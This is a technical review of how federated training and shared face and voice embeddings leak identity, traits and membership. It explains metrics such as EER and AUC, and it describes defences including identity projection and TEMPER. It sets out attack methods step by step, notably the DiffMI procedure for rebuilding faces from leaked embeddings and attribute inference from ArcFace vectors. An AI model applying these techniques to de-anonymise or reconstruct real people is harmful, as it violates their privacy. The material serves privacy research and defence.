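# Identity, Attribute and Membership Leakage from Federated Models and Shared Representations of Faces and Voices

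## Training schemes, attackers and measures of leakage

Face recognition and speaker recognition tell people apart by a photograph or a stretch of speech. Both rely on neural networks, which need recordings of thousands of people to work well. Those recordings are mostly on phones and in the archives of companies and hospitals, whose owners often cannot or will not hand them over. The owners can still train a model together while the recordings stay where they are, either through federated learning, in which they exchange changes to the model, or through representation sharing, in which they exchange lists of numbers that a network has computed from their data. These changes and numbers still derive from people's faces and voices, so they sometimes leak information, meaning that a recipient can infer from them who a person is, what traits they have, or whether their data was used in training.

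### Embeddings and verification

An embedding is a fixed-length vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a neural network computes from a face image or a stretch of speech. "Hey Siri", the iPhone feature that wakes the phone when its owner speaks those words, uses one. According to Apple, software first converts a clip of any length into 442 numbers that summarise its sound, which reflects the words, the room and the speaker. A network then maps these to an embedding of 100 numbers, which ideally depend on the speaker alone. Apple's engineers trained the network to identify which of 16,000 users had spoken, using about 150 clips from each, and then removed the last layer, which had one output per user. Without that layer, the network also produces usable embeddings for people whose clips were not used in training.

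Face networks work on the same principle, so two photographs of one person should give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. *Federated Learning for Secure and Privacy-Preserving Facial Recognition*, a review by Muhammed, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026), describes a system whose cameras lack the computing power to train a good model. Each camera finds the faces in its own pictures, runs the pretrained network FaceNet on them, and sends the resulting vectors to a more powerful central machine.

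Verification means deciding whether two samples come from the same person, and the usual way to do it is to measure the angle between their embeddings. For vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator divides out the vectors' lengths so that only direction counts. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors with the same direction give 1, and perpendicular ones give 0. The iPhone stores five vectors from the owner's set-up phrases, computes the cosine between a new clip's vector and each of them, and wakes if the average exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also rejects the owner more often.

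An attacker who has a leaked embedding, a few clips of a suspect and a copy of the network can run the same comparison as the phone.

### What leaves the device

In centralised training, users' devices send the recordings themselves to the operator's servers. Google states that it still trains most of its speech models this way, with users' consent, and that human reviewers annotate a portion of the audio. Since the operator already has the recordings, the remaining privacy question is what other people can extract from the finished model.

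McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the main alternative and named it federated learning. A client is a party that holds private data, for instance one phone. A server coordinates the clients. In each round the server picks a random fraction of them and sends each the current model weights w. Client k trains on its own nₖ examples, typically for several passes, and returns its changed weights wₖ. The server then takes a weighted average:

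w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here n is the total number of examples across the clients in the average, so a phone with 300 clips counts three times as much as a phone with 100. In this procedure, called federated averaging, the server sends out w_new and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

A client sends back an update, either as changed weights or as a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error on the client's data. If the client takes a single training step, both forms disclose the same information. The step is wₖ = w − η·gₖ, where gₖ is the gradient and η the step size. The server already has w and η, so it can recover gₖ from wₖ by subtraction and division. After many local steps, subtraction yields only a sum of many gradients, which is a less clear record of the data.

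McMahan and colleagues pointed out that a model update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. That limit still allows private data to leak. Their footnote describes a simple model of word counts in which the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a user typed. They expected large dense networks to be harder to attack, but not immune. Some later writers have been less careful. In the background section of their survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) write that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", but the survey then catalogues attacks that extract such information, which shows that the claim is wrong.

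Representation sharing sends embeddings or intermediate activations of the data. In its simplest form, each client encodes its images once with a fixed network and uploads the vectors. Vepakomma and Ponkshe (2025) stress the convenience of this in *Power Mechanism*, where the scheme needs only one round of communication and the server can fit any kind of model to the vectors, from a neural network to a random forest. Schemes also differ in how much they upload. The scheme in *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (2026) sends one summary vector per image and keeps the more detailed patch vectors on the client. In *FedPix* (2026), clients send small, human-readable images from an encoder, so that a person can inspect what is uploaded.

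Split learning is a form of representation sharing in which the client and the server each hold part of one network and train it jointly. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, set out the procedure:

1. The client runs its data through the first layers, as far as an agreed "cut layer", and sends the activations at that layer to the server.
2. The server runs the remaining layers, compares the result with the correct labels, and computes gradients backwards as far as the cut layer.
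3. The server returns the gradient at the cut layer, and the client uses it to adjust its own layers.

In the basic version, the client also has to send the labels. For speaker recognition the label is the speaker's identity, so this would reveal the most sensitive item. A U-shaped variant avoids this by looping the network back to the client, which keeps the last layers and the labels.

Split learning is attractive partly because it requires less computation from clients. With 100 clients and a standard image benchmark, Vepakomma and colleagues report about 0.15 teraflops of computation per client for split learning against 29.4 for federated learning. They report more traffic per client for split learning than for federated learning with 100 clients (6 GB against 3 GB), but less with 500 (1.2 GB against 2.4 GB).

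Split learning and federated learning differ in privacy because the information they share differs in how finely it separates individual samples. *LightSplit* (2026) notes that a split-learning server receives activations for every sample, whereas a federated update combines everything the client trained on in that round. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) explains that clients in split federated learning, a hybrid of the two, send both activations and parameter updates, which an attacker can exploit jointly.

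### Use in products

MIT Technology Review reported in December 2019 that Apple used federated training across users' phones for Siri's speaker recognition, and that since iOS 13, released that September, it had combined this with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. *Improving on-device speaker verification using federated learning with privacy* (Granqvist, Seigel and colleagues, 2020), an Apple paper, describes a narrower use. Real devices trained a helper model that predicts vocal characteristics of the speaker, with 5,000 users contributing to each update. The helper's predictions then served as an extra training signal for the speaker embedding. On the verification test, this lowered the equal error rate (defined below) from 10.10% to 9.50%, compared with 9.95% for a helper trained only on Apple's limited central data.

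Google followed in 2021 with its own wake phrase, "Hey Google". XDA Developers' *Google is using federated learning to improve Assistant's "Hey Google" accuracy* noted a new opt-in setting for some users that year. *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training* (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2022) reports that, as of March 2022, nearly 300,000 phones checked in for training each day and each round combined the updates of 400 of them. The median phone held 175 clips averaging 1.7 seconds.

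The model that did best with live users combined federated and central training. Google ran 500,000 steps of central training alongside each federated round and gave the central weights ten times the influence in the average. Compared with a centrally trained control, this model reduced a proxy for false activations by 19–23%. A product described as "federated" may therefore have been trained partly on data held centrally rather than on phones.

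Federated training is further from use in products for faces than for voices. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* says that, on home devices with cameras, the same setting (off by default) also covers stored images, which the device uses to detect gestures, gaze and lip movement. These images are close to face data, but the task is not face recognition. Muhammed and colleagues review about twenty federated face recognition projects, all of them research systems, and name no shipped product.

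### What attackers want and where they stand

An attacker may have any of four goals. Identity inference links a vector, an update or a model to a particular person. Attribute inference deduces a trait such as age, accent or gender. Reconstruction rebuilds the original image or recording. Membership inference determines whether data was used in training, which is harmful when the purpose of the training set reveals something about the people in it. In an example from *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an attacker who establishes that someone's record helped to train a cancer model has probably learned that the person has cancer.

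Record-level membership inference tests whether one exact recording or image was in the training data. Person-level membership inference uses other samples of a person to test whether any of that person's data were included. The person-level version is more relevant to someone who suspects that a company trained on her voice, because she can provide samples of her voice but rarely has the particular clip. Bai and colleagues also describe source-level attacks, which trace a known training record to the client that held it. If each client is one person's phone, this nearly identifies the person.

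Papers use the term "membership inference" in different ways. *VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the test of whether an utterance came from an enrolled speaker, which is identity inference under the definitions above.

Achieving one goal can also help an attacker achieve another. In *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2023) reconstructed one-second voice commands from a single client's gradient, then identified the speaker by running the reconstructed audio through a speaker verification model.

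What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on position.

| Vantage point | What the attacker holds | How the attacker can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's separate update, round after round | Send clients a doctored model |
| Fellow client | Every version of the global model it receives, and its own updates | Upload a doctored update |
| Holder of the finished model | The final weights, or only the model's outputs | Choose which inputs to test |
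| Recipient of embeddings | A vector for each image, clip or person | In split learning, return doctored gradients |

The standard assumption in this field is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. Such an attack is hard to detect because it does not change the training process. The server sees more than any other party in federated learning unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of many clients' updates.

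A fellow client has less information, but it can still subtract the previous global model from the new one and then remove its own contribution. This leaves the combined contribution of all the other clients, which is a single hospital's update in a collaboration of two hospitals but a blend of 399 updates in a round of 400 phones. Someone who obtains only the finished model gets a single snapshot, while participants may collect dozens or hundreds of versions during training.

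### How to measure an attack

The most common measure in voice work is the equal error rate (EER). A trial is a pair of recordings, and the system gives each pair a similarity score. For a threshold θ, let P_fa(θ) be the share of different-speaker pairs that score above it (false matches) and P_miss(θ) the share of same-speaker pairs that score below it (missed matches). Raising θ lowers P_fa and raises P_miss. The EER is their value at the threshold where they are equal. Apple's best "Hey Siri" network reached 4.3% in a test on 200 users. According to *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization* (2020), the scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs overlap completely at an EER of 50%, so the attacker does no better than guessing. A low EER is good for a product that verifies its owner but bad for someone who wants a vector to be anonymous.

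The EER weights the two kinds of error equally, which few attackers would do. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) observes that an attacker may accept many false alarms in order to miss few targets. An investigator drawing up a shortlist would make that trade, but a blackmailer would want a few nearly certain identifications. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that attacks with almost the same EER can differ a hundredfold in this latter respect. The EER also averages over people, which hides how individual risk changes. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) reports that this risk shifts strongly with the attack and the anonymisation method.

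Four other measures recur in the literature.

AUC, the area under the curve, summarises an attack's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of real targets that the attacker flags) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-targets that the attacker wrongly flags). The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hard and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, an area under an error curve for which lower is better, so their figures are not comparable with those in other papers.

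When an attacker searches a gallery of known people, the rank-1 identification rate is the share of searches in which the highest-scoring entry is the right person. Chance is one divided by the size of the gallery, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing that size. A rank-1 rate of 1% is equal to chance in a gallery of 100 people but a hundred times better than chance in a gallery of 10,000.

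Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, suits attribute inference. If 90% of the clients are men, an attacker who always guesses "man" scores 90% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy, which is no better than random guessing.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, say 0.1% or 0.01%, is the share of real targets the attacker still identifies when false accusations are that rare. The ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds that the attacker is right. If an attack identifies 10% of targets at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 1,000. For an attack with an EER of 36%, judged at its equal-error threshold, the ratio is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. Tsaprazlis and colleagues estimate the worst-case privacy loss as the natural logarithm of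 this ratio, or of the matching ratio for negative results if that is larger.

Measuring attacks at very low false-positive rates requires very large tests. One evaluation used 100,000 trials for each condition, half of them different-speaker pairs, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% corresponds to five false matches. With so few false matches, small differences between attacks at that rate mean little.

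Low false-positive rates matter because most searches include far more non-matching people than matching ones. Suppose someone compares an embedding of an unknown speaker with those of 10,000 known people, one of whom is the speaker. At a false-match rate of 1%, about 100 wrong people pass the threshold (9,999 × 0.01), so even if the system never misses a true match, only about one match in 101 is correct. At a false-match rate of 0.01%, about one wrong person passes, but if the stricter threshold catches only 10% of true targets, still only about one match in eleven is correct.

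With a pool of only 20 candidates and the original 1% false-match rate, the attacker should expect 0.19 wrong matches, and a match is correct about 84% of the time. Both searches use the same embedding and network, but the attacker in the smaller one knows more beforehand, as a server would if it already knew which 20 employees belong to a client. Published tests seldom reflect either situation. For example, the development trials from the VCTK speech collection in *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) contain 695 same-speaker pairs and 9,721 different-speaker pairs, a ratio of 1 to 14.

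### Why the test people must be strangers

In many attacks, the attacker trains a model, such as a classifier that predicts gender from an embedding. Whether the result carries over to new people depends on how the experimenters split their data. If they split it by clip, the same speakers appear in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then score well by recognising individual speakers and linking each one to a gender, without learning anything about how women's and men's voices differ. Microphones and rooms can provide similar shortcuts. A claim about people outside the training data therefore requires a split by person, so that nobody appears in both sets.

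Apple's experiment shows how the two kinds of figure differ. Granqvist and colleagues report that their network picked the right speaker out of 18,700 for 83.59% of new clips. All of those speakers were in its training data, and the layer that produced the answer has no output for anybody else, so the 83.59% does not measure how well an attacker could recognise a new speaker. The 9.50% EER comes from a separate verification test, which compared 234 enrolled profiles with clips from their owners and from impostors, 65,545 pairs in all.

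A harder check is to test the attack on a different dataset. Tsaprazlis and colleagues adapted one of their attack models on one collection of real speech and tested it on another, so the two collections shared neither speakers nor recording conditions.

Overlap is legitimate in attacks that are not meant to work on strangers. For example, a server that tries to recognise a returning client from one round to the next is targeting people it already has data on. Person-level membership inference requires a particular kind of overlap, in which some of the test people were in the target model's training data, others were not, and all the clips the attacker uses for the test are new. If the two groups also differ in accent, age or microphone, the attacker may be detecting that difference rather than membership.

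## What a face embedding reveals

A face recognition network has to keep identity in its embeddings, because the matching step, such as the one that unlocks a phone, receives nothing else. Anyone who obtains an embedding, by stealing a database or by taking part in a hospital federation that shares embeddings instead of photographs, can compare it with other faces in the same way.

Networks trained for other tasks can also retain information about identity. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that a network trained only to tell women from men in photographs also learned to recognise individuals and races, including some races missing from its training data. A plausible reason is that the features that separate the sexes, such as jaw shape, also differ between individuals. They concluded that, for some tasks, censoring the unwanted trait cannot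 prevent this kind of learning.

### Recognition networks and general-purpose ones

How much identity an embedding retains depends on the encoder, the network that turns an image into the embedding. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) measures this for six encoders. ArcFace and AdaFace are face recognition networks. The other four serve image search and fraud checks: CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on unlabelled images to produce general visual features, and SSCD was trained to spot copies of an image. George, Yeh and their colleagues work at Persona Identities, an identity-verification company, and ask whether a business that is not allowed to use biometrics can still run such encoders on pictures that contain faces.

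The researchers took 20 photographs of each person from two collections of celebrity pictures, CelebA and VGGFace2. They trained an attacker on 320 people, set its threshold on 80 others for a false-match rate of 0.01%, and tested it on 80 more who were not used in either step. The attacker is a matrix W, fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which maps each embedding into a smaller space. Two images count as the same person if the cosine similarity of their mapped vectors exceeds the threshold.

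The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that passed when the attacker had 16 images of each person in the training data. The "projected" columns refer to a protection described below.

| Encoder | CelebA | CelebA, projected | VGGFace2 | VGGFace2, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 94.0 | – | 79.6 | – |
| AdaFace | 94.2 | – | 66.1 | – |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
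| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The attacker matched at most a fifth of the pairs with the general encoders. But the false-match rate was so low that a positive result was still strong evidence of a true match. It multiplied the odds by nearly 2,000 for CLIP on CelebA, and by 160 even for DINOv2 on VGGFace2. George and colleagues call the general encoders robust, but they are robust only compared with face recognition models.

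The factors are rough because the test is small. CelebA supplied about 6,400 different-person pairs, so a single false match gives a rate of 0.016%, which is above the target. Another experiment in the same paper, under nominally the same conditions but with fewer repetitions, gives 7.3% for CLIP on CelebA instead of 19.8%. The gap between recognition networks and the rest is far too wide for this uncertainty to matter, but the ranking of SSCD, DINOv2 and DINOv3 is much less certain.

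Some of what the attacker matches may be the background rather than the face. George and colleagues blurred the face in both photographs of a pair and measured how far the similarity fell, then repeated the test by blurring an equal area around the face. Blurring the face lowered the similarity more for recognition networks, while the two areas mattered about equally for the general encoders. When the researchers gradually uncovered the background, the general encoders soon scored a different face pasted into the same scene higher than the same person in a different scene. An attacker could use the background to link two photographs from one event, but it would help less in finding the person in a new setting.

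### Deleting the directions that separate people

If the differences between people lie along a limited number of directions, an operator can delete those directions before storing or sharing anything. George and colleagues do this with one fixed matrix. They first average each person's embeddings, so that pose, lighting and background largely cancel, which gives a mean μᵢ for person i. Subtracting the mean of all these means, μ_C, leaves one difference vector per person. These vectors become the columns of a matrix M, which the researchers factor by singular value decomposition:

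M = [μ₁ − μ_C, …, μ_m − μ_C] = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the difference between people lies along each. With U_r for the first r of them and I for the identity matrix, the projection and the protected embedding are

P = I − U_r U_rᵀ,  z̃ = P z / ‖P z‖

Multiplying by P subtracts the part of z along the r directions, and the division restores the length to 1. Suppose two people differ only along the first axis of a plane, with embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Removing that axis and rescaling turns both embeddings into (0, 1), so no attacker can tell them apart.

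The researchers removed 256 of DINOv2's 768 directions and 192 from each of the other models, which is half of DINOv3's 384. This cut CLIP's match rate from 14.1% to 2.3% on VGGFace2, but only from 19.8% to 13.0% on CelebA, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the projection drives access "to near-chance". A matrix fitted on one collection usually worked on the other too. In one case, however, with a single image of each person in the training set, using the matrix from the other collection raised CLIP's match rate from 3.5% to 13.0%. That rise probably reflects the small test again, since deleting information cannot help an ideal attacker.

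The projection made embeddings from three of the four encoders only slightly less useful. George and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to label objects in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and compared accuracy before and after projection. With CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 97–100% of its original accuracy and a linear classifier kept at least 93.5%. With SSCD, the two classifiers kept 85.4% and 83.3% respectively, but SSCD kept 95% of its top-ranked hits in finding copied images, the task it was built for. The researchers did not apply the projection to ArcFace or AdaFace, because it would remove the identity information that these face-recognition encoders are built to capture.

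P removes only differences between people's averages, and the argument for it covers only attackers who draw linear boundaries. The researchers therefore also trained a small neural network as the attacker. With 16 images per training person, it matched 0.5% of pairs on projected CLIP embeddings from CelebA. But the linear attacker matched 13.0% from the same vectors, so the neural network's failure is poor evidence of safety.

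### From an embedding back to a face

Template inversion generates a face image from a face embedding ("template" is the biometrics industry's word for a stored embedding). The embedding may represent one photograph, or it may be a class embedding, the single vector that stands for a person in a recognition model. An embedding is useful only with the network that produced it, whereas an image can be shown to people and to other recognition systems. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attacker with limited access, who holds one leaked embedding and can run images of their choice through the network. The attacker never sees the network's training photographs and uses public or synthetic faces instead.

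Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, search for a suitable face with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in stages. Theirs is a standard one trained on celebrity portraits, and they do not retrain it for a new victim. Write F for the recognition network, G for the picture generator and z* for the leaked embedding. The attack runs as follows:

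1. Draw random noise arrays and discard those that deviate from a normal distribution or whose picture contains no detectable face. Only 0.06% survive. Collecting 1,000 takes 2.7 hours, and the same 1,000 serve for every later attack.
2. Run the 1,000 pictures through F and keep the three whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to z*.
3. Starting with the best of the three, add a small change δ to its noise x, and adjust δ up to 100 times to increase cos(F(G(x + δ)), z*). A limit on the size of δ keeps the picture looking like a face.
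4. Stop when the cosine reaches 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the network, which is about the highest value that two genuine photographs of one person reach. Otherwise move on to the next candidate, and at the end keep the best.
5. Test the picture on recognition networks that played no part in the search, using other photographs of the same person.

The last step matters because a search of this kind can produce a picture whose artefacts fool only F. When a cruder version of the search was run against ArcFace, ArcFace matched the resulting faces to other photographs of the victim 99.6% of the time, but the older FaceNet did so only 61.3% of the time. With the full method, the FaceNet figure was 91.0%. The early stop mainly saved time in Wang and colleagues' comparison, although they present it as a further guard against such overfitting. Without it, an attack took 530 seconds instead of 256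 and succeeded slightly more often.

The attack was tested on four networks using 1,000 photographs of 100 people from LFW, a collection of news pictures. Averaged over the three networks not under attack, reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings matched other photographs of the victim in 93% of comparisons, and those from FaceNet embeddings in 66%. The rates for DCTDP and PartialFace, which are designed to resist inversion, were 91% and 80%, both higher than FaceNet's. Random faces from the same generator almost never matched (0.06% in the ArcFace test and 0.91% in the FaceNet test), so the matches depend on information in the embedding. However, these rates use equal-error-rate thresholds, and a bank would require a closer match.

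People could also recognise the reconstructed faces. Ten participants saw reconstructions from PartialFace embeddings next to photographs of three candidates, chosen because they looked alike. On LFW, participants picked the right person 80.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

An attacker with a copy of the network can compute exactly how each change to the noise affects the similarity. The attack then takes 1,300 passes through F and two to four minutes per face on one data-centre processor. An attacker who can only submit images and read the similarities needs far more passes. Against PartialFace, about 40% of identities became recognisable after 20,000 queries.

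An image reconstructed from a face embedding is a new picture of the same person. An embedding of a few hundred numbers discards most of the detail specific to one photograph, and the reconstructions scored only 0.33 on a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1.

An attacker can also train a network that maps embeddings straight to faces. This takes longer to set up, and the result works for one recognition system only, but it then inverts each new vector without a search. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, ran 70,000 public portraits through the target network to get pairs of faces and 512-number embeddings. Their generator has three parts, trained in stages. Four small networks draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, another draws the skin, and a larger one merges these layers with a background and receives the embedding a second time. That second look turned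 out to be essential. The main training signal is the template loss,

L = (1/d) Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̂ᵢ)²

where t is the original embedding, t̂ is the embedding of the generated face and d is their length. Further terms compare pixels, textures and 40 facial attributes.

Shen and colleagues describe their attacker as having black-box access, which means it can submit images and collect embeddings but can't see inside the network. However, the usual way of minimising the template loss requires derivatives through that network, so it is safer to treat their results as those of an attacker who has a copy of it.

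The threshold in this study is stricter, with a false-match rate of 0.1%. On LFW, faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings matched other photographs of the victim 95.1% of the time when compared using ArcFace, and 94.1% when compared using ElasticFace, a recognition network that was not used to train the generator. ElasticFace embeddings were harder to invert, and faces rebuilt from them matched about 74% of the time using either network.

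The rates fell steeply on AgeDB, a collection that shows the same people at very different ages. ArcFace matched only 33.0% of the faces rebuilt from its embeddings to other photographs of the same person, and ElasticFace matched 24.9%. ElasticFace still matched 85.7% to the photograph used to make the embedding, so the generator had captured how the victim looked in that picture. Genuine photographs taken decades apart also match less often, but the main comparison has no baseline of genuine pairs, so it does not show how much of the drop is due to age alone.

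The findings above concern recognition embeddings. George and colleagues ran four inversion attacks, including DiffMI, on ArcFace and on the four general encoders, with 100 or 200 victims each. The attacks succeeded 67% to 100% of the time on ArcFace. On the general encoders, DiffMI almost never succeeded, and the other three attacks succeeded 1% to 9% of the time. Even these few successes may be accidental, because the test used a lenient threshold. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, random faces passed a similar test on CelebA photographs about 4% of the time with FaceNet embeddings. Projection made no consistent difference. However, some of the attacks were designed around ArcFace, and George and colleagues acknowledge that a failed inversion does not prove that an embedding is private.

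### Gender and ethnicity

A face embedding also carries traits that nobody trained the network to predict. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an attacker can read gender, and membership of one of four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, from ArcFace embeddings. The attackers learned from labelled VGGFace2 photographs and were tested on other collections, IJB-C for gender and RFW for ethnicity. The researchers excluded 556 test people whose names also occurred in the training data, so that the attackers were tested only on people they had not seen in training.

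The researchers ran four kinds of attacker and counted only the best result, which they call worst-case leakage. The best balanced accuracy was 96.0% for gender (chance is 50%) and 90.0% for ethnicity (chance is 25%).

How accurately gender can be predicted from a face embedding depends heavily on the attacker's classifier. On the same unprotected embeddings, logistic regression, which can draw only linear boundaries, reached 65.1% balanced accuracy, while a neural network reached 95.8%. The researchers then applied LEACE, an established method for preventing linear classifiers from predicting a trait. Logistic regression fell to 48.0%, below chance, but the neural network still reached 96.0%. The identity projection of George and colleagues belongs to the same family as LEACE, offers the same kind of guarantee against linear classifiers, and performed about as well in their usefulness tests.

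No method can remove gender completely and leave recognition intact. A person's recorded gender is the same in every photograph, so a stored vector R that determines who the person is also determines their gender C. The uncertainty about C that remains once R is known, written H(C | R), is then zero. Complete removal would require H(C | R) to equal H(C), the uncertainty without R, which is above zero whenever the population contains more than one gender. Removal also protects only people whom the attacker does not already know, because an attacker with a labelled vector of the same person can match the two and read the trait off the label.

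TEMPER looks for the best compromise. It replaces an embedding x of 512 numbers with a shorter vector,

r(x) = (W x + b) / ‖W x + b‖

The matrix W and the offset b start from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most. During training, a classifier keeps learning to predict the trait from r(x), while W and b change to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. That goal alone would reward giving everyone the same vector, so a second term prevents this by keeping the similarity between two vectors of the same person close to its original value.

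The table shows the price, as the percentage of same-person pairs in IJB-C that the system still recognises at a false-match rate of 0.1%.

| Gender leakage at most | Pairs recognised | Ethnicity leakage at most | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.0 (no removal) | 97.6 | 90.0 (no removal) | 97.6 |
| 60 | 94.2 | 40 | 95.0 |
| 55 | 92.1 | 30 | 89.1 |
| 52.5 | 82.4 | 27.5 | 79.6 |

Most of the gender signal can be removed with little loss of recognition, but removing the last few points reduces recognition sharply. Lowering gender leakage from 55% to 52.5% reduces recognition by nearly ten points. At 52.5%, the system fails to recognise 17.6% of genuine pairs instead of 2.4%. At a stricter false-match rate of 0.01%, the share of pairs recognised drops from 96.3% to 71.0%. FaRM, the best of ten earlier methods, recognised 76.7% of pairs at the same gender leakage and the looser false-match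 rate.

Much of the protection comes from shortening the vector. Keeping only its 22 leading components, without using any gender labels, lowered gender leakage to 58.4%, with 82.3% of pairs recognised. Leakage figures mean little without recognition rates, because Öztürk and colleagues also found methods that appeared private because they had made the vectors useless for recognition. One brought gender leakage close to chance by making everyone's vector nearly identical, but it recognised fewer than 0.1% of genuine pairs.

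The figures in the table depend on where the attacker's training data came from. When the researchers trained attackers on half the people in each test collection and tested them on the other half, gender removal mostly held, with one setting still near chance, but ethnicity removal did not. Ethnicity leakage at the setting that recognises 95.0% of pairs rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, and every setting they tested leaked at least 27.5%. A server that already holds labelled faces from the same population as its clients would have this advantage.

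### Activations from the middle of a network

In split learning, a client sends intermediate activations rather than a finished embedding. To save bandwidth, it may send only the largest activations, as a list of values and a list of their positions. Some researchers have suggested that sending less also reveals less. In August 2026, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek tested this in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* by attacking the values and the positions separately.

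The client holds the first layers of a network trained to name the person in a small photograph, using 526 people from the FaceScrub collection. These layers output 4,608 activations, and the client sends only the largest 5%, about 230, to a server. The server is the attacker and has other photographs of faces. It runs them through the client's layers and trains a decoder to rebuild each photograph from the activations the client would send. It then rebuilds the victim's face, computes a FaceNet embedding of the rebuilt image and searches for a match in a gallery of 211 people with one photograph each. The gallery never includes the photograph the client processed, and a random guess would be right 1 time in 211, or 0.47%.

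Searches using the full set of activations ranked the right person first 38.4% of the time. Keeping only the largest 5% of activations reduced this to 24.9%. Keeping only their positions, without their values, gave 24.5%, while keeping the values but moving them to random positions gave 1.1%. The positions record which of the network's visual filters responded most strongly and where in the picture, and this pattern differs from face to face. By the researchers' formula, transmitting the pattern takes at most 0.29 bits per activation, or about 165 bytes for a whole face.

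In that experiment, the decoder's training data could have included other photographs of the people in the gallery. The decoder might then have learned a typical face for each person and returned that instead of reconstructing a face from the activations. Hoefler and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a decoder trained on 60% of the people and a gallery drawn entirely from the other 40%. Identification from positions alone fell from 24.5% to 20.8%, still 44 times chance, so the overlap accounts for only a small part of the success. However, the client's own network had trained on all 526 people, including those in the gallery, and its activations may separate them better than they would separate strangers.

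A common audit method, which searches for an image whose activations match the observed ones, would have missed this leak. The search resembles DiffMI's but uses no trained image generator. Given only the positions, it produced images with a structural similarity of 0.08 to the originals, compared with 0.75 for the trained decoder. The client cannot easily fix the leak, because sending the values at random positions stops it but reduces the server's accuracy at its own task from 74% to 20%.

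## What a voice embedding reveals

*Understanding Hyperspherical Geometry of ECAPA-TDNN Embedding* (2026) traces the current way of training speaker-recognition networks to ArcFace and similar face-recognition networks. A voice embedding therefore identifies its owner for the same reason that a face embedding does. Many networks built for other tasks, such as those that transcribe speech or detect breaking glass, also process people's voices, and the vectors they compute often identify the speaker too.

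### How a network learns to separate speakers

Many of the attackers described below use the network introduced in *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020). It computes features for each short stretch of sound, combines them into a weighted summary of the whole clip, and condenses that summary into the embedding.

During training, the network also has one vector w_k for each training speaker k. These vectors and the embedding x all have length 1, so the product of w_k and x is the cosine of the angle θ_k between them. *Utterance-level Aggregation For Speaker Recognition In The Wild* (2019) gives a common form of the loss for a clip from speaker y:

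L = −log [ e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s cos θ_j) ) ]

The scale s (30 in that paper) magnifies differences between cosines, and the loss subtracts the margin m (0.4) from the correct speaker's cosine. Suppose a clip has a cosine of 0.7 with its own speaker's vector and 0.5 with one other speaker's. Without the margin, the loss is about 0.002, so the network learns almost nothing more from the clip. With it, the 0.7 counts as 0.3 and the loss is about 6, so training keeps moving the clip's embedding towards its own speaker's vector and away from the other. *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers* (2026) describes a similar setup, an ECAPA-TDNN with embeddings of 192 numbers and a margin of 0.2, which applies to the angle instead of the cosine.

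After training, the developers discard the speakers' vectors, as Apple did with the last layer of its "Hey Siri" network. The 2019 network was trained on 5,994 speakers and tested only on other speakers.

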